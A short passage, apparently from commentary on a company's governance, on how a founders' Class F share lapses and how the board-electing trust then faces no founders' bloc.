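The founders' judgment may be better than that of the trustees or the market, but it will have to stay good for a long time, even as fewer founders remain. The Class F share lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With three left, two of them could direct a majority of the votes. Once the share lapses, the trust will still elect most of the board and will no longer face opposition from the founders' bloc.
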